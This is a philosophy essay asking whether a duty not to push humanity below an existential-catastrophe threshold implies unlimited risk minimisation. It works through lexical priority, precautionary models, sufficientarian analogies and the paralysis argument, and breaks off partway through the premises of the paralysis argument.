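# Threshold Duties Under Uncertainty: Does a Duty Not to Ruin Humanity's Prospects Become a Duty to Minimise Risk Without Limit?

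## What a threshold duty is and how the argument runs

In the ethics of humanity's long-term future, a threshold duty is a duty not to bring humanity's prospects below a stated level. It does not require those prospects to be any higher than that level. The level is usually set so that falling below it means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

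On its face the duty is modest, since a person or government that stays above the threshold has done everything the duty requires and may pursue other aims freely. But nobody can be sure that a given act will not end in catastrophe, so no option is certain to satisfy the duty. The natural next step is to require the agent to minimise the chance of catastrophe. If the duty also outranks every other aim, the agent must do this however much it sets back those aims.

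### Limits and goals

A moral theory can require an agent to minimise the number of killings, whoever commits them, so that the agent ought to kill one person if that prevents five other killings. Alternatively, it can limit the agent's own conduct, so that the agent must not kill even to stop other people from killing. The political philosopher Robert Nozick called limits of this sort side constraints. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) explains, other people's rights determine how one may treat them and are not items to weigh when comparing end states. Pomona College's lecture notes *Nozick on Rights* give the standard example of a town sheriff who could execute one innocent person to save ten others from dying in a riot. The execution would leave more people alive, but a side constraint against killing forbids it.

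The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls a moral reason against some kind of act an agent-centred constraint if the agent has less reason to prevent further acts of that kind than to avoid performing one. Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, have held that certain constraints are absolute, so that no consequences could justify breaking them. A duty is agent-relative if it concerns what I do, and agent-neutral if it concerns what happens, whoever causes it.

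A limit leaves people free to do other things as long as they comply with it. Someone who kills nobody today has fully complied with the prohibition on killing and can spend the day on anything else permissible, whereas someone whose goal is to reduce killing could always do more. "Do not push humanity below the line" is worded as a limit. Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher of technology, wrote something similar. As quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he wrote that the existence or essence of humanity as a whole must never become "a stake in the hazards of action".

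### Why anyone would add a duty toward the future

Ordinary prohibitions protect particular people, and they seem not to apply when the victims may never exist. Which sperm meets which egg depends on timing down to fractions of a second, so almost any large policy changes who is born later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out a case that the British philosopher Derek Parfit built on this fact. A community uses up certain natural resources instead of conserving them, which makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. The people who live in the depleted world would very probably never have been born if the community had conserved, and their lives are still worth living, so the choice has made none of them worse off. Anyone who accepts the person-affecting intuition, that "what is bad must be bad for someone", has to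 conclude that the community did nothing wrong, which Parfit thought plainly mistaken.

Extinction makes the difficulty sharper, because no later people exist at all. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong when it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) that Scanlon does not accept impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle; the objection has to come from some individual's point of view. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring suffering or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. On contractualist grounds, she accepted only the last two, which are harms to people who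 exist. If those are the only reasons, an extinction that neither harmed nor distressed anyone alive would wrong nobody.

An impersonal duty, one that agents owe to no one in particular, would fill this gap. Parfit at one stage proposed something similar. Since people who never exist have no personal reasons for us to cite, he appealed to the impartial reasons of people who do exist. Among the rival proposals, Johann Frick's explains the wrong of extinction by what it would mean for humanity as a whole, while Beard and Kaczmarek argue that we can wrong possible people by failing to give them the benefit of a good life, even though non-existence is not worse for them. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, contrasts an undirected duty to do good with directed duties, which are owed to someone, and claims that distant future people already hold rights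 against us as "expected persons", meaning persons with a sufficient probability of existing. If Floris is right, duties owed to people fill much of the gap, and an impersonal duty is less needed.

Someone who accepts an impersonal duty still has to decide how much it demands. The best-known impersonal theory, total utilitarianism, requires the greatest possible sum of well-being. It can therefore favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are very good, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

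Andreas Mogensen has a different reason for resisting a duty to maximise. Southan explains it in *Summary* with an imaginary woman named Hiroko, who would be equally content with any of her options. It seems permissible for her to have a mildly happy child when the alternative is no child, and to have no child when she could have had a gloriously happy one. Given both judgements, it is hard to see why she would do wrong by having the mildly happy child when she could have had the gloriously happy one. They would be different children, so neither choice makes any child worse off than that child would otherwise have been. Mogensen concludes that raising the average well-being of far-future people is good, perhaps supremely good, but not obligatory.

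His argument concerns improvements in average well-being and does not establish a threshold duty. But such a duty would be useful to someone who accepts his argument and still believes that ruining humanity's prospects would be a grave wrong, because it forbids the ruin and permits any outcome above the threshold.

### What lies below the line

Extinction is the obvious candidate, but it is too crude. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can count. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a loss if successors with comparable intelligence and sentience take its place. These two points refine the candidate to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". That still omits futures that people who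 study these risks fear about as much: a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a world dictatorship that technology makes permanent, or climate change that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

Most writers deal with this by defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's 2020 definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves asks what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow destroys no potential, because the best future is still possible. Yet the arrival of such a regime ought to count as a catastrophe,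 because it moves so much probability from good futures to bad ones.

Greaves therefore prefers a definition in terms of expected value: an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently removes a large share of the value humanity's future can be expected to have. Expected value is an average over all the possible futures, with each future's value weighted by its probability. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies when

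E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that α might be 90% and that 50% would also be reasonable; the concept is vague, and she thinks a definition should leave it so. To see the formula at work, put the value of immediate extinction at 0 and humanity's present prospects at 100. Let the dictatorship be worth 5 if it lasts and 100 if someone overthrows it. Its arrival leaves an expected value of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The loss is 94.05, which exceeds 90, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even on the stricter setting.

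Greaves reads "if C" as a question about what would follow if C happened, not about what we would infer from learning that C had happened. Otherwise, if a dictatorship had secretly become permanent, the public's discovery of this would count as an existential catastrophe, when the catastrophe was the takeover itself. She argues that once "potential" is properly understood, definitions by lost potential and by lost expected value are equivalent, so the familiar wording can stay.

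Greaves also notes that philosophers dispute whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. The answer depends partly on how one values lives that never begin. A more abstract definition, which Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* attributes to Martin Peterson, avoids this dispute. It ranks outcomes on a scale of desirability and counts an outcome as catastrophic if it scores at or below a chosen value n. This gives a threshold duty the cutoff it requires, whatever the scale measures.

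### What it means for an option to carry a risk

In standard decision theory, each option has possible outcomes, each with a probability. An option's probability of catastrophe is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes below the line. Some of that total may be background risk, the probability of catastrophe that remains whatever the agent does.

These probabilities depend on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on uncertainty illustrates this with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and she cannot tell which is which. A fully informed doctor would prescribe the cure, but given her evidence, Jill ought to prescribe drug A, even though she can be certain that it is not the best drug for the patient.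 A threshold duty that guides people under uncertainty has to use "ought" in this evidence-relative sense, because nobody could follow an instruction to choose whichever option will in fact avoid catastrophe.

Stefánsson distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, we know the probability of a catastrophe, as we roughly do for an asteroid strike. In the second, we know only that one outcome is more likely than another. In the third, we know only that a catastrophe is possible. The argument is easiest to state when the probabilities are known.

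### The argument in six premises

The argument has no standard statement, so the version below is a reconstruction from work on deontology (the family of moral theories built on duties and constraints), risk, and existential catastrophe.

1. The duty has lexical priority over other aims: no amount of any other good can outweigh any amount of what the duty protects.
2. Crossing the threshold is all-or-nothing. An outcome either lies below the line or it does not.
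3. Every option has some chance of crossing the threshold.
4. Under uncertainty, an option with a lower chance of crossing the threshold always satisfies the duty better.
5. The duty covers risks from other people and from nature as well as risks from one's own acts.
6. More resources can almost always lower the risk further.

The conclusion is the minimisation rule, under which an agent must always choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and may use other values only to break exact ties. It closely resembles Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that those pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Since the risk can almost always be lowered further, an agent who follows the rule almost never reaches a point where they may stop reducing it.

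The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, without endorsing, a model of absolute constraints that includes both lexical priority and the all-or-nothing line (premises 1 and 2). The model gives each act a pair of numbers. The first is −1 if the act violates the constraint and 0 if it does not; the second measures everything else. Acts are ranked by the first number, and the second is used only to break ties. Peterson's definition of catastrophe draws an equally sharp line, since an outcome that scores exactly n is catastrophic but would not be if it were even slightly better.

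The same encyclopedia entry supports premise 3, the claim that no option is free of risk. According to the entry, all our actions plausibly carry some risk of violating a constraint, because anything one does might cause an innocent person's death. Greaves makes a similar point about the long run. Helping somebody across the road can change who is later born, and could lead, through events nobody could foresee, to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later.

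Premise 4 extends the duty from cases of certainty to cases of uncertainty. In the two-number model, it follows from averaging the first number over an act's possible outcomes. An act with a 2% chance of violating the constraint has an expected first number of −0.02, and one with a 1% chance has −0.01, so the less risky act ranks higher whatever the second numbers are.

The wide scope of the duty (premise 5) matches a common opinion. Beard and Kaczmarek report that most people think causing human extinction, "or failing to prevent it", would be very wrong. On that view the duty becomes agent-neutral, and a government that ignores an approaching asteroid breaches it even though the government did not set the asteroid on its course.

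Premise 6 is empirical rather than moral. A government that already searches for asteroids can build another telescope, and one that already screens for new diseases can screen more people more often. The further reduction in risk may be tiny, but the premise requires only that it be greater than zero.

### Four policies

Suppose a government must choose one of four policies. Each has a known probability of existential catastrophe, from all sources together, and a score for all its other benefits, such as prosperity, health and liberty.

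| Policy | Probability of existential catastrophe | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100 |
| B | 1% | 95 |
| C | 0.5% | 60 |
| D (total surveillance) | 0.45% | 10 |

Moving from A to B halves the risk and gives up 5 units of other benefits. Moving from B to C halves it again and gives up 35. Moving from C to D removes another 0.05 percentage points of risk and gives up 50. The benefits given up per percentage point of risk removed therefore rise from 5 to 70 to 1,000.

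Under the minimisation rule, the government must choose D, whatever it must give up to do so. Other benefits count only as a tie-breaker, and the four probabilities all differ. If the government's advisers then found a fifth policy with a risk of 0.449% and no other benefits, it would have to switch to that policy.

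## How the duty becomes a rule to minimise a probability

It is clear what an absolute duty requires when we know which acts would breach it, but much less clear when an act only might breach it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to extend the duty to such cases. Zero risk tolerance forbids every act that has any chance of breaching the duty, however good its consequences. Maximal risk tolerance forbids only acts that are certain to breach it, so good enough consequences can justify any other act. A risk threshold forbids acts whose chance of breach exceeds some level between zero and one.

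Zero tolerance forbids almost everything, though it may seem the natural choice for an absolutist. If, as Kant held, one must always keep one's promises, zero tolerance makes everything people could do this afternoon wrong, because there is some chance that they once promised not to do it and have forgotten. The same problem arises for Elizabeth Anscombe's view that nobody may ever knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that may convict only when it is certain of guilt will never convict anyone, but if courts may convict on less than certainty, the justice system as a whole will almost certainly punish some innocent people, and those who set it up know this.

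Huemer finds the same pattern in theories that rank some goods above all others. Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser benefits could outweigh losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. A donor who agrees and wants to do the most good must choose between relieving poverty and funding an art school that might produce a masterpiece. Anyone has some small chance of producing a masterpiece after enough training and pay, so the search could absorb every charitable donation in the world, just as a government can always build one more telescope to look for asteroids.

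Under maximal tolerance, the absolute duty forbids only acts that are certain to ruin humanity's prospects. Almost nothing is certain, so the duty would almost never apply. A government could adopt a policy with a 99% chance of ending humanity if the policy's other benefits were large enough. A risk threshold avoids both this extreme and the opposite one of tolerating no risk, but Huemer points out that two acts can then each fall below the threshold while their combined risk exceeds it.

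Someone might try to make zero tolerance livable by narrowing the duty to forbid only intentional harm. An absolutist version of the doctrine of double effect holds that it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but that it can be permissible to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. A military pilot may not know whether his bombs will kill civilians, but perhaps he knows for certain that he does not intend them to. Huemer replies that the uncertainty returns when the pilot cannot be sure whether the people he does intend to harm are innocent. That reply has little force here, because nobody doubts that humanity includes innocent people. But the narrowed duty would hardly constrain anyone. A laboratory that accidentally releases an engineered virus does not intend to end civilisation, and neither does a government that starts a nuclear war in the hope of winning it.

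### From forbidding risk to ranking it

Zero tolerance forbids all four of the policies described earlier and leaves the government with no permissible choice, so it is not yet a duty to minimise risk.

Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad does not help either. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medications would each cure the disease, but they may also trigger a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously use the safest one. If a death has infinite disutility, however, any positive probability of death gives an expected utility of minus infinity. The three medications therefore rank equally, and the doctor may use any of them. For the same reason, all four policies rank equally and the government may choose the riskiest.

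The two-number model described earlier avoids this by putting deaths and lesser harms on separate scales. If a death scores −1 on the first scale, the medications score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the safest one ranks highest. But Smith notes that the model also rules out driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache if the drive has a 0.00000001 chance of killing somebody. Driving scores worse on the first scale than staying at home, however many people's headaches the painkillers would relieve. Smith's own solution lets agents disregard sufficiently small risks.

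Philosophers have used the same two-scale device to state the precautionary principle precisely. This principle has shaped environmental law and chemical regulation. Under the Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. That wording is too loose to settle most choices. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches therefore proposed in 2021 that agents should maximise "lexical utilities", and Daniel Steel and Bartha developed the proposal in 2023.

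Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the model. It turns the two numbers into utility functions: u₁, which is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and u₂, which covers ordinary costs and benefits. For an option A and possible states of the world s₁, …, sₙ, the expected utility at the first level is

EU₁(A) = Σ p(sᵢ | A) × u₁(A, sᵢ).

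Each state in which A leads to catastrophe contributes its probability multiplied by −1, and every other state contributes nothing. The sum is therefore

EU₁(A) = −P(catastrophe | A).

The agent should choose B over A if EU₁(B) is greater than EU₁(A), or if the two are equal and EU₂(B) is greater than EU₂(A). Since EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, maximising it means minimising that probability, which is the minimisation rule.

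The four policies score (−0.02, 100), (−0.01, 95), (−0.005, 60) and (−0.0045, 10). Policy D, total surveillance, wins on the first number alone. It would also beat a policy with a risk of 0.4500001% and a million units of other benefits.

Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the model to cases with several possible catastrophes, partly to answer the complaint that the principle cannot explain how to divide resources among them. If equally bad catastrophes can happen together, the agent should minimise the expected number of them. Stefánsson reports an exception to this rule for "terminal" catastrophes, after which nothing else makes any difference. In those cases, the agent should minimise the probability that any catastrophe occurs.

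The two instructions can conflict. Suppose one policy carries a 1% chance of two catastrophes together, and another carries a 1.5% chance of a single catastrophe. The expected numbers of catastrophes are 0.02 and 0.015, so the second policy is better if the catastrophes are ordinary. If they are terminal, the first policy is better because it carries a lower chance of any catastrophe. Extinction fits the description of a terminal catastrophe well, but a permanent dictatorship fits less well because some dictatorships are far worse to live under than others. The model can represent that difference only on its second scale.

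### What the model gives up, and why its defenders accept it

The lexical utility model keeps every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. If outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that, for some probability p, the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, tests this with an extreme case in which C is an existential catastrophe, B is a fantastic future for society, and A is the same future with one extra minute of happy life for one person. Continuity implies that some small enough chance of existential catastrophe is worth accepting for that minute.

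Many people reject this, which gives lexical priority some intuitive support. But people also cross the road again to pick up a dropped £5 note, accepting a slight chance of death for a slight gain. Stefánsson grants that this habit does not show that refusing such gambles would be irrational.

He also shows how much a planner must give up to refuse them consistently. He ranks all outcomes from worst to best in small steps and assumes that, for any three neighbouring outcomes, the planner would exchange the middle one for a good enough gamble between the other two. He also assumes that whenever the bad prize in a gamble gets one step worse, some improvement in the odds makes up for it. Applying the second assumption repeatedly lowers the bad prize until it is the worst outcome. If the planner's indifference carries over from each gamble to the next, the planner will risk existential catastrophe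 for the smallest possible improvement to an already excellent future.

To avoid that conclusion while keeping the rest of the reasoning, Stefánsson exempts the steps that lead into catastrophic outcomes. Lexical priority (premise 1) thus depends on a line between catastrophic outcomes and all others (premise 2). His trilemma concerns the problems that arise if that line is vague, or if tiny differences in harm decide which side an outcome falls on.

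Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could outweigh any chance, however small, of a public health catastrophe. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2019), most people who defend the principle as a decision rule accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, to avoid being accused of absolutism. Premise 1 is therefore more extreme than the usual case for precaution.

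Bartha and DesRoches defend the lexical model on pragmatic grounds that do not depend on lexical priority being correct. According to Stefánsson, they describe two situations in which the model is reasonable. In one, the stakes are high and people must act, but the probabilities and utilities are too indeterminate for a standard calculation. In the other, people would accept a trade-off in principle, but no realistic benefit is large enough to justify one. Steel and Bartha add that the model may be a good enough approximation, and may produce better results in practice than a theory that requires precise probabilities.

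Huemer recommends giving the duty a large but finite weight instead of lexical priority. If a breach that is certain to happen counts as much as losing W units of ordinary goods, a probability p of breach counts for p × W. A policy's score is its other benefits minus p × W. The table gives the results for three values of W and includes the fifth policy that the government's advisers might discover.

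| Policy | Risk | Other benefits | W = 1,000 | W = 10,000 | W = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100 | 80 | −100 | −3,900 |
| B | 1% | 95 | **85** | −5 | −1,905 |
| C | 0.5% | 60 | 55 | **10** | −940 |
| D | 0.45% | 10 | 5.5 | −35 | **−890** |
| Fifth policy | 0.449% | 0 | −4.49 | −44.9 | −898 |

If W is 1,000, the government should choose B, and if W is 10,000, it should choose C. If W is 200,000, it should choose D, which the lexical rule would also require if there were only four policies. In that range the lexical model is a good shortcut, because it gives the same answer without an estimate of W. But the lexical rule requires the government to switch to the fifth policy, whereas a government with a W of 200,000 should stay with D, because removing another 0.001 percentage points of risk is not worth 10 units. It should switch only if W exceeds 1,000,000.

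For any finite weight, some reductions in risk are too small to justify a given sacrifice. The pragmatic defence therefore supports the lexical rule as a rough guide when a large risk can be cut with a tolerable sacrifice, but not unlimited sacrifices for ever smaller reductions. The defence is also weak where two options carry nearly equal risks, because applying the model then means ranking probabilities that, on the defence's own assumptions, may be very rough. For example, total surveillance might prevent some catastrophes but also make a permanent dictatorship more likely, and nobody with only rough estimates could be confident that it lowers the overall risk by 0.05 percentage points.

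Huemer's formula does not specify the size of W. Anyone who thinks that a catastrophe would prevent trillions of future lives may choose a weight so high that the formula favours D or the fifth policy anyway. That person would still be weighing costs against benefits, and could choose a different policy if the costs rose or the estimate of W fell.

### When a social minimum becomes a maximum

The same escalation occurs in debates about distributive justice when a threshold has absolute priority. Sufficientarians hold that distributive justice is a matter of everyone having enough. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, divides this view into two theses. The positive thesis is that badly off people should have at least some priority. The negative thesis is that trivial benefits to well-off people never take precedence over a significant benefit to a badly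 off person, however many well-off people would gain. The philosopher Roger Crisp illustrates the negative thesis with a choice between relieving the pain of a few disadvantaged people and giving one chocolate each to a vast number of rich people. He thinks no number of chocolates could outweigh relieving the pain.

The view looks undemanding. Once everyone has enough, society may apparently do as it likes with what is left over. Widerquist argues that there will never be anything left over, given three factual hypotheses. He offers no evidence for them but considers them uncontroversial:

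1. Society can provide enough income for everyone who is healthy.
2. Even if it spends everything it has, society cannot prevent every illness, accident and crime that pushes somebody below the sufficiency level.
3. Spending more on health and safety will nevertheless bring more people up to that level.

Suppose the state lowers the speed limit by one mile per hour. Drivers lose a trivial amount of convenience, and slightly fewer people die or suffer serious injuries. If slower traffic pushes anyone below the line by reducing their income, the state can compensate them with money, which it cannot do for someone who has died. The negative thesis therefore requires the lower limit. It then requires further reductions until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars, or slower traffic has damaged the economy so much that another cut would push more people below the line than it would save.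 By the same reasoning, the thesis requires society to close the chocolate industry, because transporting chocolate and its ingredients sometimes causes accidents. Society must spend everything above the sufficiency level on health and safety, so that level becomes a maximum as well as a minimum.

Widerquist argues against letting sufficientarians exempt health and safety. Sufficiency is about people's overall welfare, he says, so it makes no sense to give absolute priority to those who lack enough because of poverty but not to those who lack enough because of illness. The exemption would also remove most of the cases in which the negative thesis makes a practical difference. Another proposal gives strong priority to people below a lower line and no weight to benefits above a higher one. Widerquist answers that the higher line would then become the social maximum. Between the two lines, small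 benefits to enough people could once again outweigh a large benefit to a few, which the negative thesis was meant to rule out. He concludes that sufficientarians must give at least some weight to small benefits above the line, even if this means chocolates sometimes come before pain relief. This is close to Huemer's finite weight.

The main structure of the analogy with catastrophe holds. Hypotheses 2 and 3 correspond to the claims that no option is free of risk and that more resources can almost always lower it. Successive cuts in the speed limit resemble the moves from policy A to policy D, because in both cases the sacrifices add up and the demand for more never ends. The economic limit on precaution also applies, since a precaution that left society too poor to track asteroids or contain epidemics would raise the risk of catastrophe, and the minimisation rule would forbid it.

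But Widerquist doesn't need a principle about very small chances, because over millions of journeys a lower speed limit almost certainly saves somebody. By contrast, moving from C to D lowers the probability of catastrophe by five in ten thousand, and will very probably make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. The case for that sacrifice depends on premise 4, which ranks options by their chance of crossing the threshold.

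The two duties also differ in how they treat the people who make sacrifices for them. A duty of sufficiency cannot require sacrifices that push people below the sufficiency level, because that would defeat its purpose. A duty concerned only with humanity's prospects would allow present people to live in misery as long as their misery did not raise the probability of existential catastrophe, so this maximum could be much lower than Widerquist's.

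### Whether a duty can be multiplied by a probability

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) challenges the step from certainty to risk. He argues against what he calls the multiplicative model, in which the rightness of an act depends on the product of probabilities and values. The lexical utility model is an example, since it multiplies −1 by the probability of catastrophe.

Tenenbaum accepts that multiplying value by probability makes sense for someone who wants to maximise some value, like an investor comparing expected returns. The deontologists he defends do not have this aim, and hold that rules govern acts directly. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, an act with a one-in-ten chance of being a lie need not express a tenth as much disrespect, or any at all.

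He also argues that uncertainty changes which acts are available to a person. Suppose a man has promised his wife something and cannot remember what. The most likely possibility is that he promised to buy yoghurt, though even that is not very likely. If duties were weighted by their probability, he ought to buy yoghurt, because that would maximise expected promise-keeping. On Tenenbaum's account, the man ought to find out what he promised. If he cannot, he can no longer intentionally keep that promise, and he may instead owe his wife an apology or need to make amends in some other way.

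Risk still matters on this account, because killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with different rules. Deontologists might forbid killing, permit endangering someone only for a very significant good, and permit trivial risks for small goods. They could then approve of a high-speed chase to stop a murderer but not one to extract an apology from a rude driver. Tenenbaum doubts that these categories are simply bands of probability. In his example, he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than a person he fired at from ten metres away, but only the shooting would count as endangering someone.

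Tenenbaum imagines three people drowning in a bay to the left of a boat and three in a bay to the right. The boat can reach only one bay in time, and its chance of success is 0.97 on the left and 0.98 on the right. He thinks the rescuer may toss a coin so that both groups have a fair chance. A duty to minimise the probability of failure would require the rescuer to go right.

A threshold duty of this kind would forbid acts that endanger humanity's future. It could rule out policy A as reckless without obliging the government to move from C to D. The boundary of "endangering" is vague, and Tenenbaum argues that a very slight difference in risk cannot by itself make an impermissible act permissible.

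He makes an exception for options that differ only in risk. If two life-saving pills are alike except that one has bad side effects in one case per million and the other in two, it may be wrong to give the riskier pill, because the safer one is available. This exception doesn't restore a duty to minimise risk in the government's choice between C and D, because D costs 50 units more.

High stakes are a more serious problem for Tenenbaum. In another of his examples, he charges children to pet his llama, which he knows does not spit. Then he learns that one child is so allergic to llama saliva that it would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. He suggests that he may no longer know that the llama will not spit, so that letting her pet it now counts as endangering her. If higher stakes make knowledge harder to have, the risk of extinction would make it hardest of all. A government might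 never know that an ordinary policy is safe for humanity, and almost everything it did could count as endangering humanity. Tenenbaum can appeal to the rule that permits trivial risks, but he would then have to explain why some risks of extinction are trivial when a tiny risk to one child is not.

Tenenbaum's reply also depends on the duty being about the agent's own acts. Premise 5 extends the duty to dangers from nature and from other people, which turns it into a duty to secure an outcome. A government that builds a defence against asteroids is trying to make humanity's survival more likely, and one defence serves that purpose better than another if it leaves a lower probability of catastrophe. Tenenbaum's objection to multiplying does not apply here, because he allows that such reasoning suits agents who aim to bring something about. He can block the minimisation rule for a duty not to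 endanger humanity, but limiting a duty to prevent catastrophe requires a different argument. The obvious option is to deny premise 1, since a government can regard a lower risk as better without accepting every sacrifice needed to achieve it.

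## Not causing a catastrophe and preventing one

The duty not to push humanity below the line limits an agent's own actions, whereas premise 5 makes the agent responsible for every source of danger. Someone could reject premise 5 and accept the other five premises, but they would still have to explain what the narrower duty requires when every act carries some risk.

### Three readings of the duty

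Suppose a government stores samples of an engineered virus that could end civilisation. It can leave them in storage, or burn them, with a small chance that some escape on the way to the furnace. It can also burn them and send soldiers to destroy similar samples abroad, though the fighting might release a virus. The table splits the probability of existential catastrophe over the next century by source. For simplicity, at most one source ever causes a catastrophe, so the probabilities can be added.

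| Option | Release while carrying out the option | Later release of the government's samples | All other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Burn | 0.1% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Burn and raid | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

On one reading, which we can call the no-increase duty, the government must not raise the risk above what it would have been if it had done nothing. Leaving the samples alone always satisfies this duty. If the government may offset a risk it creates against a risk it removes, all three options comply, because none takes the total above 1%. If it may not, even burning the samples is a breach, because it creates a 0.1% chance of a release during the burning.

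Offsetting doesn't help projects that add risk and do nothing to reduce it. A new airport might make infections spread slightly faster and have no other effect on the risk of catastrophe. If the duty has lexical priority, the government must not build the airport, however useful it would be. But the government never breaches the duty by building nothing, so the duty tends towards inaction.

The government could instead minimise the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe itself, now or later. This own-record duty counts the first two columns of risk, which add up to 0.3% for leaving the samples, 0.1% for burning them and 0.4% for the raid. The government must therefore burn the samples, accepting a risk now to reduce the risk that it causes a catastrophe later. It may not launch the raid, even though the raid would make the world safer.

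A total-risk duty counts risk from every source, so it requires the raid. After the raid, a 0.2% risk remains abroad, which the government might reduce by placing permanent inspectors in every foreign biology department or by deciding who may study virology. The minimisation rule requires such further reductions and has no natural stopping point.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar rejects the total-risk reading of ordinary duties, as deontologists usually do. Unlike Tenenbaum, he thinks deontologists can multiply the strength of a reason by a probability. These reasons can be agent-relative, so a parent can have a stronger reason than a stranger to save the parent's drowning child. A government can likewise give special weight to the chance that it will itself cause a catastrophe. Ranking options by probability (premise 4) therefore does not commit anyone to premise 5.

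### Choosing a baseline

The no-increase duty compares the actual risk with a baseline, so the verdict can change with the baseline. If "doing nothing" means carrying on as before, guards keep watching the samples and the baseline is 1%. If it means taking no action at all, the guards go home, the freezers fail, and the baseline is, say, 2%. A careless attempt to burn the samples that left the total risk at 1.9% would then comply. But if the government had already agreed to burn the samples safely, the natural baseline would be 0.8%, and leaving them in storage would be a breach.

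The baseline could also be the level of risk at an earlier time. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends a temporal account of harm as one part of a hybrid view. A temporal account compares people's situation with how things were before, whereas the more prominent counterfactual account compares it with how things would otherwise have been. The two comparisons give different results whenever the risk of catastrophe is already changing. If background risk is falling, a temporal baseline would permit a government to slow the fall as long as the risk stayed at or below last year's level, but a counterfactual baseline would not.

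The counterfactual baseline is too lenient in other cases. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine an arms trader whose customer, a brutal dictator, will buy the same weapons from a competitor if the trader refuses. The sale leaves the dictator's victims no worse off than if the trader had refused, but it still seems wrong. Under the same baseline, every laboratory racing to engineer dangerous viruses could excuse its work on the ground that another laboratory would have done it.

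Sometimes an agent does seem to be excused because the outcome would have happened anyway. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a driver who unknowingly cuts off a bank robber in traffic. The robbery happens a few minutes later and somewhat differently, but the driver has not harmed its victims. The difference may be that the arms trader supplies the means of killing, while the driver only changes the timing of a robbery. If so, we cannot tell what an agent has done just by comparing levels of risk.

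The own-record duty needs a baseline to determine which catastrophes count as the agent's own. Suppose a private company would have stored the samples just as badly if the government had not taken them. On a counterfactual test, the government is not responsible for the 0.3% risk of a later release. Leaving the samples then adds nothing to its record, so it must leave them. The answer also depends on whether the government treats its future carelessness as a fact to plan around or as something it can avoid.

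The total-risk duty can rank options without a baseline, because it compares their totals. But those totals depend on what everyone else would do if left alone, so a duty to intervene everywhere depends on predicting their behaviour. If foreign governments were about to destroy their samples anyway, burning the government's own samples might leave a total risk of 0.3%, while the raid would raise it to 0.6%.

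### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen show how the ordinary ban on doing harm can lead to inaction. Their argument starts from the effects of everyday acts on later people and isn't specifically about existential catastrophe.

1. Almost anything a person does may change who is born. Even a drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day.
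2. The people born as a result, and their descendants, will harm some people and benefit others. Some will cause fatal car crashes. Others will exist in place of people who would have caused them.
3. The original driver has no reason to expect these remote harms to outnumber the remote benefits, or the reverse.
4. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing a similar harm, and stronger than the reason to provide a similar benefit.
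5. The reason to provide a benefit is not stronger, to any similar degree, than the reason to allow it to happen.
6. Under uncertainty, people should weight these reasons by probability.

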